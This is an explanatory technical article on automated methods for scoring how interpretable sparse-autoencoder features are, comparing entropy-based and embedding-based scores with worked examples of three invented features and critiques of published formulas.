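# Scoring the interpretability of learned features without human judges

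## What is being scored, and what a good score should track

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is doing internally. A common first step is to split the network's internal activity into many parts, called features, and then say what each one stands for. An interpretability score estimates how far a feature stands for a single thing a person could understand. People first made these judgments by reading examples, and they still do for small samples. But a single network can have millions of features, so most scoring is now automated.

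### Tokens, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens. A token is often a word or part of a word, and each has its own ID number in the model's vocabulary. Tokens depend on exact spelling, including spaces, so a vocabulary typically lists "Monday" and " Monday" (with a space in front) separately, and their ID numbers don't show that they are the same word. Inside the model, each token becomes a long list of numbers, which every layer revises in turn. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) is a collection of interpretability tools from the Qwen Team. In the largest dense model it covers, the list has 5,120 entries and there are 64 layers.

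Interpreting a network's individual units, its neurons, mostly doesn't work. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts and monosemantic if it responds to only one. A popular hypothesis, known as superposition, is that polysemantic neurons arise because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a direction, a particular mixture of many neurons. The directions overlap somewhat, which does little harm as long as only a few of the concepts are present at once.

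A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to recover those directions. It has two layers. The encoder takes the model's list of numbers for a token and turns it into a much longer list that is almost entirely zeros. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original from the few entries that are left:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + f₃(x)·d₃ + …

Here x is the model's list for one token, b is a constant offset, dᵢ is feature i's direction, and fᵢ(x) is that feature's activation, which measures how strongly it fires on this token. Training pushes the rebuilt list towards the original while penalizing feature activity. Some designs replace the penalty with a fixed limit. For example, the SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* keep only the 50 or 100 largest activations and set the rest to zero.

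Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token. One feature fires on both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. SAE training doesn't specify which concepts to find. It produces numbered, unnamed directions, some of which may correspond to nothing in particular. For this reason, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, call them "latents", to distinguish them from the conceptual features that a model is only hypothesized to have. Most of the literature uses "feature" more loosely, for any learned direction (or sometimes a neuron) whose activity can be measured on an input.

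To find out what a feature might mean, researchers run a large body of text through the model and collect activating examples, the stretches of text on which the feature fires. They usually also collect non-activating examples for contrast. Nearly every score starts from these two sets of examples.

### Why one at a time, and why not by hand

The number of possible internal states of a network grows exponentially with its size, so there are far too many to list. Bricken and colleagues see no way to understand such a space unless it can be divided into components that a person can understand separately. This is the reason to study features one by one, and it also means that a bad feature undermines the explanations built on it. If a feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" also fires on tax law, every account of the model's behaviour that mentions it is slightly wrong. The same researchers also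 hoped to measure how well a whole SAE was working with a single metric. They tried one based on the total information in the autoencoder and the data, but it did not generally track how interpretable the features looked to them.

The researchers therefore fell back on human judgment. One of the paper's authors rated how confident, specific and consistent an interpretation each feature or neuron allowed, without knowing which was which. Many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic if one reads only their strongest-activating examples, so the examples came from the whole activation range, divided into intervals that the annotator rated separately. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the annotator could not form a hypothesis. The median feature interval scored 12, on a scale where the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The result is convincing. It rests on 412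 intervals from 162 features and neurons, and the SAE had 4,096 features, which is tiny by current standards.

*Qwen-Scope* provides roughly 80,000 features for each of 64 layers of one model, more than five million in all. At an optimistic one minute per feature, a human rater would need about 280 working years to score the 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. About 65% of those features were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, but skipping them would still leave about a century of work.

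Language models are much cheaper than human judges. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, put the cost of writing descriptions for a million features at $200. Testing the descriptions costs roughly thirty times as much per feature, at $588 to $676 per 100,000 features for their two main tests. Their comparison with human raters covered 81 descriptions. Evidence in this field usually consists of a very large number of automatic scores checked against a small number of human ones, so it is important to know what the automatic scores are supposed to track.

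### Four properties that come apart

People who call a feature "interpretable" may mean that it is narrow, coherent, describable or learned. Good features often have all four properties, which is presumably why it is easy to measure one property and report it as another.

A feature is narrow if it fires on few distinct tokens. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, remark that a significant share of SAE features fire on a single token or a handful. Narrowness is easy to compute but doesn't reflect context. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, found separate features for different uses of the apostrophe, such as in "they'll" and "won't". Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred features in one of their larger SAEs that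 respond mainly to "the", each in different surroundings. Counting tokens cannot distinguish these features. A feature can also be clean without being narrow. Another of Bricken and colleagues' features fires on many different tokens in Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active.

A feature is coherent if its activating examples resemble one another and differ from the rest. Similarly, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) calls a feature interpretable if a person can grasp its pattern intuitively and so tell activating from non-activating examples, even if they can't put the pattern into words. However, examples can resemble one another for trivial reasons, such as being copies of the same software licence.

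A feature is describable if a sentence can predict where it fires. The prediction fails when the feature fires where the description does not apply (poor specificity) or does not fire where it does (poor sensitivity). Cunningham and colleagues print descriptions and scores for the first five features of one SAE. The description "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scores 0.55, while "actions performed by a subject or object" scores −0.11, which is worse than having no description. A low score is hard to interpret because the feature may have no coherent pattern, the model that wrote the description may have missed the pattern, or the pattern may not be in the input text. Paulo and colleagues report a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of the input text.

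Unlike the other properties, the fourth cannot be established from the examples alone. A feature is learned, as meant here, if it reflects computation that the model acquired in training. An SAE is trained only on internal activity, which mixes what the model does with what was already in the text. Bricken and colleagues checked this by shuffling the weights of their trained model, which destroys whatever it had learned, and training an SAE on the shuffled model's activity. They got many features that fire on one token each, such as "span", "file" and "nature", and are therefore narrow and easy to describe. The remaining features made little sense to them, which is some evidence that training does add structure. With models of up to about 7 billion parameters, Heap and colleagues found that in many settings the features of randomized networks got explanation scores similar to those of trained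 ones. Better evidence comes from intervening, for instance by switching a feature off and measuring which predictions get worse. The SAE is not trained on those effects, so if they match the feature's apparent meaning, the match is evidence about the model.

### Correlation, balanced accuracy and AUROC

Most scores based on prediction come out as one of three statistics, and so do most comparisons between scores and people.

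Correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. It runs from 1 (perfectly in step) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (one rises as the other falls). Pearson correlation measures how close the relation is to a straight line, while Spearman correlation compares only the rank order. Neither depends on scale, so predicted activations that are exactly half the true ones still correlate perfectly. The Arabic feature has a Pearson correlation of 0.74 with a simple detector of Arabic script. The correlation is below 1 partly because the feature is not fully sensitive. It misses some instances of the prefix "al-", and a neighbouring feature fires on them instead.

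Balanced accuracy is used for yes-or-no predictions. It is the average of the scorer's accuracy on activating examples and its accuracy on non-activating examples. Plain accuracy is nearly worthless for sparse features, because if a feature fires on one text in a thousand, a scorer that always answers "no" is right 99.9% of the time. The same scorer has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, which is chance level, because it gets every non-activating example right and every activating example wrong.

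AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC) is for predictions that come with a degree of confidence. It is the probability that a randomly chosen activating example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-activating one. Again, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose a scorer gives three activating examples 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three non-activating ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Only one of the nine possible pairs is in the wrong order (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Balanced accuracy for the same scores depends on the threshold for "yes". It is 0.67 with a threshold of 0.5 and 0.83 with a threshold of 0.35.

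Both measures give the two classes equal weight, which can make a description look better than it is. Paulo and colleagues estimate that activating examples make up less than 0.01% of the relevant text for a typical SAE feature. A description that is right about 90% of activating and 90% of non-activating examples has a balanced accuracy of 0.9. If the feature fires on one text in ten thousand, then in a million texts the description picks out 90 of the 100 that activate the feature, along with 99,990 that do not.

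### Three invented features

The following features are invented, and simple enough that one can see exactly where the four properties part company.

| Invented feature | Fires on | Activating examples | A person would probably say |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bank" | the single token " bank" | 10: five about rivers, five about money | disputable |
| "Weekday" | eight token IDs, equally: "Monday", " Monday", "monday", " monday", "Tuesday", " Tuesday", "tuesday", " tuesday" | all about Monday or Tuesday | monosemantic |
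| "Tuesday-and-pickle" | two token IDs, equally: " Tuesday" and " pickle" | 10: five for each token | polysemantic |

A person would call the weekday feature monosemantic, because its eight token IDs are just variants of two days of the week with different spacing and capitalization. The Tuesday-and-pickle feature is polysemantic on any ordinary reading, even though it fires on only two tokens. Yet the description "the words Tuesday and pickle" predicts every activation. Almost any feature can be described by joining terms with "and", so a score that tests only prediction would not penalize this one for being polysemantic.

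Whether the "bank" feature counts as monosemantic depends on whether the one concept it stands for has to be a meaning or can be a word. Cunningham and colleagues say that an ideal monosemantic feature fires only on text corresponding to a single real-world feature, and that a polysemantic one might fire in unrelated contexts. Riverbanks and savings accounts are unrelated, so "bank" looks polysemantic on that definition. The apostrophe and "the" features support this view, since they show that SAEs can separate different uses of one token, which this feature fails to do. But a model has to register which word it is reading before it can work out which sense applies, and a feature that only identifies the word "bank" still represents one thing. The examples are not enough to decide between these views or to show whether any of the three features is learned, and features like "bank" turned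 up in the model with shuffled weights.

The scores in use measure different things. Token entropy measures how narrow a feature is by how widely its activation is spread over token IDs. Embedding scores use a separate model to turn each activating example into a vector, then measure how similar the vectors are. Explanation scores use one language model (the explainer) to describe the feature and another (the scorer) to make predictions from the description. The scorer may predict activation token by token (simulation), pick the texts on which the feature fires (detection), or say whether marked tokens fit the description (fuzzing). Direct judgment uses no description. A model either picks out the one non-activating example among several activating ones (intruder detection) or rates how coherent the set of activating examples is.

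## Scoring a feature by the entropy of what activates it

Entropy measures how widely something is spread over a set of categories. It is zero when everything falls in one category and log n when n categories have equal shares. The unit is the bit for a base-2 logarithm and the nat, about 1.44 bits, for a natural logarithm. Token entropy measures how widely a feature's activation is spread over token IDs. Computing it requires only some text and the feature's activation on each token.

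### From activations to one number

Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, used token entropy to examine language models with sparsity built in. In most layers of these models, only the 64 largest entries of the internal list survive and the rest become zero, so a single neuron can play the part that a feature plays in an SAE. To find out whether this makes neurons more specialized, the researchers compute each neuron's entropy in three steps:

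1. Run N tokens of text through the model. For each token ID d, add up the neuron's activation h(i) over every position i where that token occurs, and divide by N: μ(d) = (1/N) · Σ h(i).
2. Divide each μ(d) by the sum of them all, so that the results add up to 1: p(d) = μ(d) / Σ μ(d′).
3. Take the Shannon entropy of these shares: H = −Σ p(d) · log p(d).

The entropy is 0 for a neuron that fires on a single token ID. The maximum is the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is 10.4 nats, or 15.0 bits, for these models' 32,000 tokens.

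In an ordinary 24-layer model, average token entropy was about 9.3 to 9.5 in the earliest layers, fell sharply around layers 5 to 7, then climbed back to between 8 and 9 near the output. In the two sparse models, it stayed between 6 and 7 in almost every layer and was lower in the wider model. It rose only in the last two layers, which the researchers had left dense. They conclude that the sparse neurons are more specialized.

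The published formula doesn't give a base for its "log", which makes the size of the effect hard to judge. If the figures are in nats, a neuron that fired equally on about 12,000 tokens would score 9.4, and one that fired equally on about 670 would score 6.5. In bits, the same scores correspond to about 680 and 90 tokens. The normalization in step 2 also requires activations that are never negative. An ordinary transformer's hidden values can be negative, and the formulas have no step to handle that, so the comparison between the ordinary model and the sparse ones is less reliable than the comparison between the two sparse ones.

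The three invented features are easy to score. Assume that the tokens of each feature are equally common and that the feature fires equally strongly on all of them:

| Invented feature | Shares p(d) | Token entropy | A person would probably say |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bank" | one share of 1 | 0 bits | disputable |
| "Tuesday-and-pickle" | two shares of 1/2 | 1 bit | polysemantic |
| "Weekday" | eight shares of 1/8 | 3 bits | monosemantic |

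If low entropy is good, the feature that mixes days with pickles scores better than the one that fires only on days, because the formula treats "Tuesday" as equally different from " Tuesday" and " pickle". Merging the spellings first would lower the weekday feature's entropy to 1 bit, but that would only tie the two features. The "bank" feature gets a perfect score whether or not one counts rivers and money as two concepts.

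### Frequent tokens dominate

Takahashi and colleagues describe μ(d) as the neuron's mean response to token d, but their formula divides by N, the size of the whole corpus, rather than by the number of times d occurs. N is the same for every token, so it cancels in step 2. This leaves each token's share of the neuron's total activation, which is proportional to the token's frequency multiplied by the neuron's average response to it.

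Suppose a feature fires equally strongly on two unrelated tokens, one of which is a thousand times as common as the other. Their shares of the feature's total activation are 1000/1001 and 1/1001, so the entropy is about 0.011 bits, almost the same as for a perfect single-token feature. Averaging each token's activation over its occurrences instead gives two shares of one half and an entropy of 1 bit.

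Because of this weighting, a neuron that fired at the same strength on every token would score the entropy of the token frequencies. This is below the maximum of log 32,000 because a few tokens make up so much of any text.

Averaging per occurrence has the opposite fault. A clean feature might fire on a thousand occurrences of " Tuesday" and, by chance, equally strongly on a token that appears once in the corpus. Its per-occurrence entropy is also 1 bit, because the one accidental firing weighs as much as the thousand regular ones. The numbers are identical to those of the two-concept feature above, so neither version of the score can distinguish the two cases. Requiring a minimum number of occurrences per token would help with flukes but would also exclude rare tokens.

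Other researchers use similar names for slightly different calculations. Heap and colleagues also add up activation per token ID, but only over the top-activating examples they show the explainer. Leaving out the other examples can make polysemantic features look more monosemantic than they are.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, ignore strength and count the positions at which the feature is active at all:

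π(d) = (active positions with token d) / (all active positions), H = −Σ π(d) · ln π(d)

The choice between counts and strengths matters for features that fire strongly on some tokens and weakly on others. If a feature fires with strength 10 on one token and strength 1 on another, equally common one, the count version gives an entropy of 1 bit and the strength version gives 0.44 bits. Both versions sum over occurrences, so frequent tokens dominate. Entropies from different papers are comparable only if the weighting, the pool of text and the base of the logarithm all match.

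### Whether low entropy is good

Takahashi and colleagues treat low entropy as a sign of specialization, so a feature with an entropy of zero would be ideal. Heap and colleagues treat high entropy as a sign of "abstractness", though not a direct measure of it, and by their reading the same feature is probably a trivial word detector. In their trained models, the entropy of SAE features rises from layer to layer, as they expected, since later layers should hold concepts that are less tied to particular words. Entropy stays lower in randomized networks.

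High entropy can mean that a feature stands for a concept with many wordings, like the Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues found, or that it stands for nothing in particular. Entropy alone cannot distinguish these cases. Heap and colleagues plotted entropy against how well a written explanation predicted where each feature fires (the AUROC of the fuzzing test), for features of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. In the trained model, features with higher entropy tended weakly to have worse explanations, but some were high on both measures because they activated on many different tokens that a single description still covered. A rule that favors low entropy would discard these features, which are arguably the most interesting in the sample.

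Low entropy is ambiguous too. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, a small, older language model, changing only the random starting point. They call a feature stable if it has a close match in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it has one in at most 5%. Both groups have a low-entropy cluster and a high-entropy cluster. In the low-entropy clusters, the unstable features respond to punctuation and formatting, while the stable ones respond to single words or tight sets of synonyms. In the high-entropy clusters, the unstable features respond to fragments of words, and the stable ones to concepts with many wordings.

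The automatic explanations of these features differ in the same way. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of the explanations for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. Removing stable features also damaged the SAE's reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. So a low-entropy feature may be a dependable detector of one word, or a quirk of one training run that contributes little to the reconstruction. It seems best to treat token entropy as a description of a feature's breadth and to judge its quality by other means.

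### "Semantic entropy" and its flaw

One way to repair token entropy would be to take account of what the tokens mean, so that "Monday" and "monday" no longer count as unrelated. Takahashi and colleagues attempt this with a second score, which they call semantic entropy. It takes the tokens to which a neuron responds strongly on average, with a threshold at 70% of the 99.9th percentile of average responses. For every pair of these tokens it computes the cosine similarity of their embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Each pair gets a weight equal to the product of the two tokens' frequencies. The weighted similarities go into a histogram with 1,000 bins, and the score is the entropy of that histogram:

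H = −Σ p(b) · log₂ p(b), where p(b) is the share of the weight in bin b

The researchers take a low value as a sign that the neuron's tokens are semantically coherent. The ordinary model averaged 4.3 to 4.4 and the sparse models 3.0 to 3.7.

But the entropy of a histogram measures how much the similarities vary, and says nothing about whether they are high. Take four unrelated tokens, such as " pickle", " senator", " gravel" and " Tuesday", and suppose that every pair has a cosine of about 0.05. All six pairs fall into one bin, the entropy is 0, and the neuron scores as perfectly selective. Now take " red", " blue", " green" and " crimson", with cosines scattered between 0.45 and 0.8. With equal frequencies and six different bins, the entropy is log₂ 6, or 2.6 bits. The colour neuron gets the worse score. (Counting each token's pairing with itself, as the published sum seems to, changes the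 two figures to 0.8 and 2.75 bits but leaves the order alone.)

Real cosines are never exactly equal, which reduces the flaw but doesn't remove it. Cosines between random directions in 1,024 dimensions average zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. If the bins cover the range from −1 to 1, a large set of unrelated tokens with cosines like these scores about 6 bits. A large set of related tokens whose cosines vary three times as much, around a much higher average, scores about 1.6 bits more.

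The score also depends on how many tokens pass the threshold, since it cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of pairs. The Tuesday-and-pickle feature has only one pair of different tokens, so it scores 0 however similar they are. Some of the gap between the ordinary and sparse models could come from sparse neurons having fewer tokens above the threshold.

The researchers used low semantic entropy to choose neurons for an intervention. They read each neuron's top tokens, labelled it by hand, and added a constant to its activation while the model generated text. Boosting a neuron they had labelled "number" turned the opening of a fairy tale into a string of number words. This is decent evidence about the neurons they chose, but it doesn't validate the score, because anyone labelling neurons by hand would have skipped any neuron whose tokens were incoherent. Averaging the cosines instead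 of taking the entropy of their histogram would have avoided the problem with the score.

### Entropy over the tokens a feature promotes

A feature also has an effect on what the model writes. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measure this from the weights alone, without running any text. They take the feature's direction dᵢ, apply the model's final normalization, and multiply by the unembedding matrix W_U, which the model uses to turn its internal list into a score for each token in the vocabulary:

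s = FinalNorm(dᵢ) · W_U

A high score means that the feature pushes the model towards that token. Liu and Deng keep the 100 highest scores, convert them into probabilities with a softmax, and take the entropy:

p(j) = exp(s(j)) / Σ exp(s(k)), H = −Σ p(j) · ln p(j), with both sums over the top 100 tokens

The maximum entropy is ln 100, about 4.6 nats. Each vocabulary item counts once, so corpus frequency has no direct effect. The softmax makes the entropy sensitive to the scale of the scores. Two tokens with scores of 2 and 1 have an entropy of 0.58 nats, while scores of 20 and 10 give almost zero, although the ratio is the same. Consistent with this, Liu and Deng note that without the normalization step the entropies cluster near the maximum, with a few extreme outliers.

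Output entropy, like token entropy, does not depend on what the tokens mean. A feature that equally promotes five spellings of "Tuesday" and five of "pickle" has the same entropy as one that equally promotes ten forms of a single word. Liu and Deng therefore combine output entropy with two other measures, each averaged over all pairs of the ten most promoted tokens.

- Levenshtein similarity compares spelling. It is 1 minus the number of single-character edits needed to turn one token into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. "Trust" and "distrust" score 0.625, while "ice" and "cold" score 0.
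- Cosine similarity compares the tokens' embeddings. If spellings of the same word have a cosine of 0.6 and unrelated words 0.1, the Tuesday-and-pickle set averages 0.32 and the single-word set 0.6.

A feature counts as "semantic" if it passes on all three measures, which Liu and Deng picked from 23 candidates because they overlap only moderately. One passing feature, from a layer of Google's open model Gemma-2-9B, promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". Its output entropy is only 0.08 nats, so nearly all the probability is on one token, and the cosine measure captures how closely the others are related.

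None of the three measures has a natural cutoff, so Liu and Deng set each threshold at the median for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. Half the features in that layer therefore pass each test. Averaged over layers, about 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B pass all three, but the figure for the larger model ranges from 10% to 50% with stricter or looser percentiles. The pattern across layers depends much less on the choice of percentile. In the Gemma models, the pass rate is high in early layers, dips in the middle and rises again towards the end. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, it starts near zero and climbs to over 50%.

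Llama's early features can be meaningful despite that near-zero start. Liu and Deng repeated the analysis on the input side, comparing each feature's encoder direction with the embeddings of input tokens. Llama's early layers pass this test at a high rate, and its later layers hardly pass at all. The early features respond to input tokens and the late ones promote output tokens, so a score based on only one side will fail many features that have a clear role on the other. The two tests give much more similar results in the Gemma models, which use the same matrix for input and output tokens.

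In one of two checks on the classifier, Llama-3-70B-Instruct labeled each feature by whether the five tokens it promotes most expressed one coherent meaning. These labels agreed with the classifier's at a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. However, the sample contained only features that passed all three tests or failed all three, so it left out the difficult cases.

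The other check tested causation by switching features off. Switching off a semantic feature changed the score of its most promoted token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with roughly 0.02 to 0.13 for a non-semantic feature of similar size. This confirms that the weights predict a real effect on the output. But the comparison favors the semantic feature, because the token was always the one that feature most promoted, and there was no particular reason to expect the other feature to affect it.

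### Class labels instead of tokens

Images have no readable token IDs, but the class labels in a dataset can serve as categories instead. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 49,152 features on CLIP, a model that relates images to text. For each feature, they collected the images that activated it most, added up the activation for each ImageNet class (such as "hen"), converted the totals into shares and took the entropy. They call this score label entropy and credit it to earlier work by Fry. A score of zero means that all the images have the same label. Class labels are coarser and more meaningful than token IDs, so variant spellings do not affect the score.

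High values are ambiguous here too. Among the features that Lim and colleagues could interpret, those with low entropy tended to stand for a specific class, while one with higher entropy stood for a visual style that its images shared. Many other high-entropy features were uninterpretable, but these tended to fire rarely and weakly, so how often and how strongly a feature fires helps separate broad concepts from noise. Lim and colleagues also compute the standard deviation of the label numbers. ImageNet orders its classes by meaning, so a feature that fires on related classes gets a smaller deviation than one that fires on unrelated classes. This partly fixes the problem that token entropy has with the weekday feature.

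Labels work for text as well. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) compares the full distributions of a neuron's or feature's activations across classes, using a score based on Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of entropy that measures how far apart several distributions are. The score runs from 0 to 1. On DBpedia, a dataset with 14 classes of text, the average was 0.405 for the neurons of a Gemma model, 0.621 for the features of a smaller SAE, and 0.680 for those of a larger one. Because the score uses the whole distribution, it captures cases in which a feature fires on every class but much more strongly on one. However, any label-based score can only detect concepts that line up with the labels, so a feature for sarcasm would score poorly on DBpedia.

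### What entropy is good for

A single pass over the text gives the token entropy of every feature in an SAE, with no explainer, scorer or embedding model. Token entropy is well suited to one task, finding features that fire on a single token. Those features need no elaborate explanation, and it helps to know how many there are before interpreting an average score.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, looked for single-token features with two measures other than entropy. The gap ratio is (v₁ − v₂)/v₁, where v₁ and v₂ are the two highest activations among the feature's top 20 activating tokens. Lexical purity is the share of those 20 tokens that are forms of the same word. They found 364 such features in GPT-2 Small, 331 of them in the first layer, using thresholds of 0.3 for the gap ratio and 0.6 for lexical purity and requiring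 the token to be a complete word. The automatic explanation contained the top token for 64% of these features, compared with 8% of the rest.

Cho and colleagues calculated entropy from only the ten strongest activating tokens, and it barely separated single-token features (2.23 on average) from the others (2.28). The maximum for ten entries is ln 10, or 2.30, so both averages are close to the maximum. Kurtosis, which measures how peaked a distribution is, separated the groups clearly (2.65 against −0.08), though the researchers point out that the gap ratio had already selected for peaked features. A feature that fires on only one token ID has an entropy of exactly zero when the calculation covers every token in the text, so limiting it to ten entries removes most of the measure's usefulness here.

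Cho and colleagues call all the remaining features "polysemantic". The weekday feature and the Tuesday-and-pickle feature would both be among them, because each fires equally on its top two tokens and so has a gap ratio of zero. Measures of concentration can pick out "bank" from the three invented features, but telling the other two apart requires information about what the tokens mean.

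## Scoring a feature by the similarity of its examples

An embedding score is based on the cosine similarities between the vectors that a separate embedding model produces for a feature's activating examples. Unlike token entropy, it can reflect that " Tuesday" is closer in meaning to " Monday" than to " pickle". The embedding model can be small, so the score takes far less compute than asking a large language model about every feature.

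### The average cosine

The simplest way to combine the cosines is to average them. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, did this to grade lists of tokens. Their tuned lens takes a vector from inside a language model, applies a learned adjustment for the layer it came from, and uses the model's own unembedding matrix to list the tokens that the vector favours. An older method, the logit lens, skips the adjustment. To compare the two, the researchers embedded each of the k tokens in a list with BPEmb, a public set of embeddings for words and word fragments, and averaged over all pairs:

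I = (1/k²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(tᵢ, tⱼ)

The sum includes each token's cosine with itself, which is always 1, so ten perpendicular vectors score 0.1 rather than 0. This is harmless if every list has the same length. A bigger problem is that the score has no natural zero. For one set of directions in Pythia 125M, a small language model, the tuned lens averaged 0.167 and the logit lens 0.116. With randomly shuffled weights, they averaged 0.116 and 0.070. The tuned lens beats its random baseline by 0.051 and the logit lens by 0.047, so nearly all of the tuned lens's apparent advantage has nothing to do with what the model learned, a problem Belrose and colleagues warn about.

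They also found that the score tends to miss two kinds of list: tokens related by grammar, and tokens that make sense only as a group. For example, " York", " Deal", " Year" and " Testament" all follow "New", but no two of them are closely related.

Suppose we score the three invented features by embedding each example in context, which gives the cosines below. From here on, the averages exclude each example's cosine with itself.

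| Invented feature | Assumed cosines | Average |
|---|---|---|
| "Weekday" (8 examples, one per token ID) | 0.6 for every pair | 0.60 |
| "Bank" (10 examples) | 0.7 within a sense, 0.2 across senses | 0.42 |
| "Tuesday-and-pickle" (10 examples) | 0.7 within a word, 0.1 across words | 0.37 |

Ten examples form 45 pairs. For "bank", 20 pairs share a sense and 25 do not, so the average similarity is (20 × 0.7 + 25 × 0.2) / 45, or 0.42. The weekday feature now scores highest, as it should. But the score hardly distinguishes a feature that responds to one ambiguous word from one that responds to two unrelated words.

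### What an average hides

A feature whose examples form one loose cluster around a vague theme, with a cosine of 0.37 for every pair, would have the same average as the Tuesday-and-pickle feature, whose examples form two tight clusters. An average can also hide a minority concept. If nine of the ten examples were about Tuesday and one about pickles, the average would be 0.58, almost as high as the weekday feature's 0.60.

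Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) measure these two things separately in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. SemanticLens is a method for examining vision networks. It collects the images that most strongly activate a neuron or an SAE feature, crops each to the part that matters for the activation, and embeds the crops with a model such as CLIP. In their ImageNet experiments, about 30 images per neuron were enough for the average embedding to stabilize.

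Their clarity measure is the average cosine over pairs. They compute it without comparing the pairs one by one:

clarity = n/(n − 1) · (‖ū‖² − 1/n)

Here n is the number of examples and ū is the average of their vectors, each first scaled to length 1. The shortcut works because the squared length of a sum of vectors includes the dot product of every pair. For "bank", ‖ū‖² is 0.48 and the formula gives 0.42, the same as before.

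To measure polysemanticity, Dreyer and colleagues let a standard clustering algorithm divide the examples into two groups, add up the vectors in each group, and compare the two sums:

polysemanticity = 1 − cos(sum of group 1, sum of group 2)

If the algorithm finds the obvious split, the Tuesday-and-pickle feature scores 0.87 and the "bank" feature scores 0.74. The weekday feature has no obvious split, and dividing its examples evenly gives a score of 0.14. These scores separate the weekday feature from the other two much more widely than the averages did.

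Polysemanticity scores are hard to interpret without clarity scores. Suppose a feature has no pattern, and every pair of its ten examples has a cosine of 0.1. An even split gives a polysemanticity of 0.64, lower than for "bank". With 30 such examples it drops to 0.38, because adding up many vectors reinforces the small component they share, so the two sums point in more similar directions. A feature can therefore get a moderate polysemanticity score because its examples are unrelated, and only its clarity of 0.1 shows this. The measure is also limited because it always uses two groups, even for a feature with three or four meanings.

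SemanticLens also compares features with one another. It measures the similarity of two features as the cosine between their average embeddings, and the redundancy of a set of features as the average similarity of each feature to its nearest neighbour. A network may still need every feature in a highly redundant set. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of zebra stripes and boarfish stripes, which are similar in meaning but which a network may use quite differently if it has to tell the two animals apart.

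### Weighting examples by activation

Specialized features fire on a handful of images and broad ones on thousands, so no fixed number of top examples suits them all. For this reason Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, use a large set of images and weight each one by how strongly the feature fires on it. Their MonoSemanticity score, which they applied mainly to SAEs trained on CLIP, takes three steps:

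1. Embed all N images with a separate vision model (DINOv2 in the main experiments) and compute the cosine s(n, m) for every pair.
2. Rescale the feature's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Call the results a(n).
3. Weight each pair's cosine by the product of the two activations, and average: MS = 1/(N(N − 1)) · Σ a(n) · a(m) · s(n, m), summing over all pairs of different images.

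The formula in step 3 is the published one, but it can't have produced the published scores, which go up to 1.00. Suppose a feature fires at full strength on 50 of 50,000 images, and those 50 have cosines of 0.9 with one another. The weighted sum is 50 × 49 × 0.9, or 2,205. Dividing it by all 2.5 billion ordered pairs gives about 0.0000009. For a score near 1.00, nearly all the images would have to have identical embeddings and activate the feature fully.

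The denominator should almost certainly be the sum of the weights:

MS = Σ a(n) · a(m) · s(n, m) / Σ a(n) · a(m)

This gives 0.9 for the same feature. It also fits the paper's results for CLIP's original neurons. These respond to some degree to nearly every image, so a properly weighted average should come out close to the average cosine between arbitrary images, with little variation from neuron to neuron. In the last layer, the neurons average 0.0135 with a standard deviation of 0.0002. Under the printed formula, their scores would also rise and fall with each neuron's typical activation. (The shortcut for clarity works here as well. The numerator equals ‖Σ a(n)u(n)‖² − Σ a(n)², where u(n) is image n's embedding scaled to length 1, so nobody needs to go through 2.5 billion pairs.)

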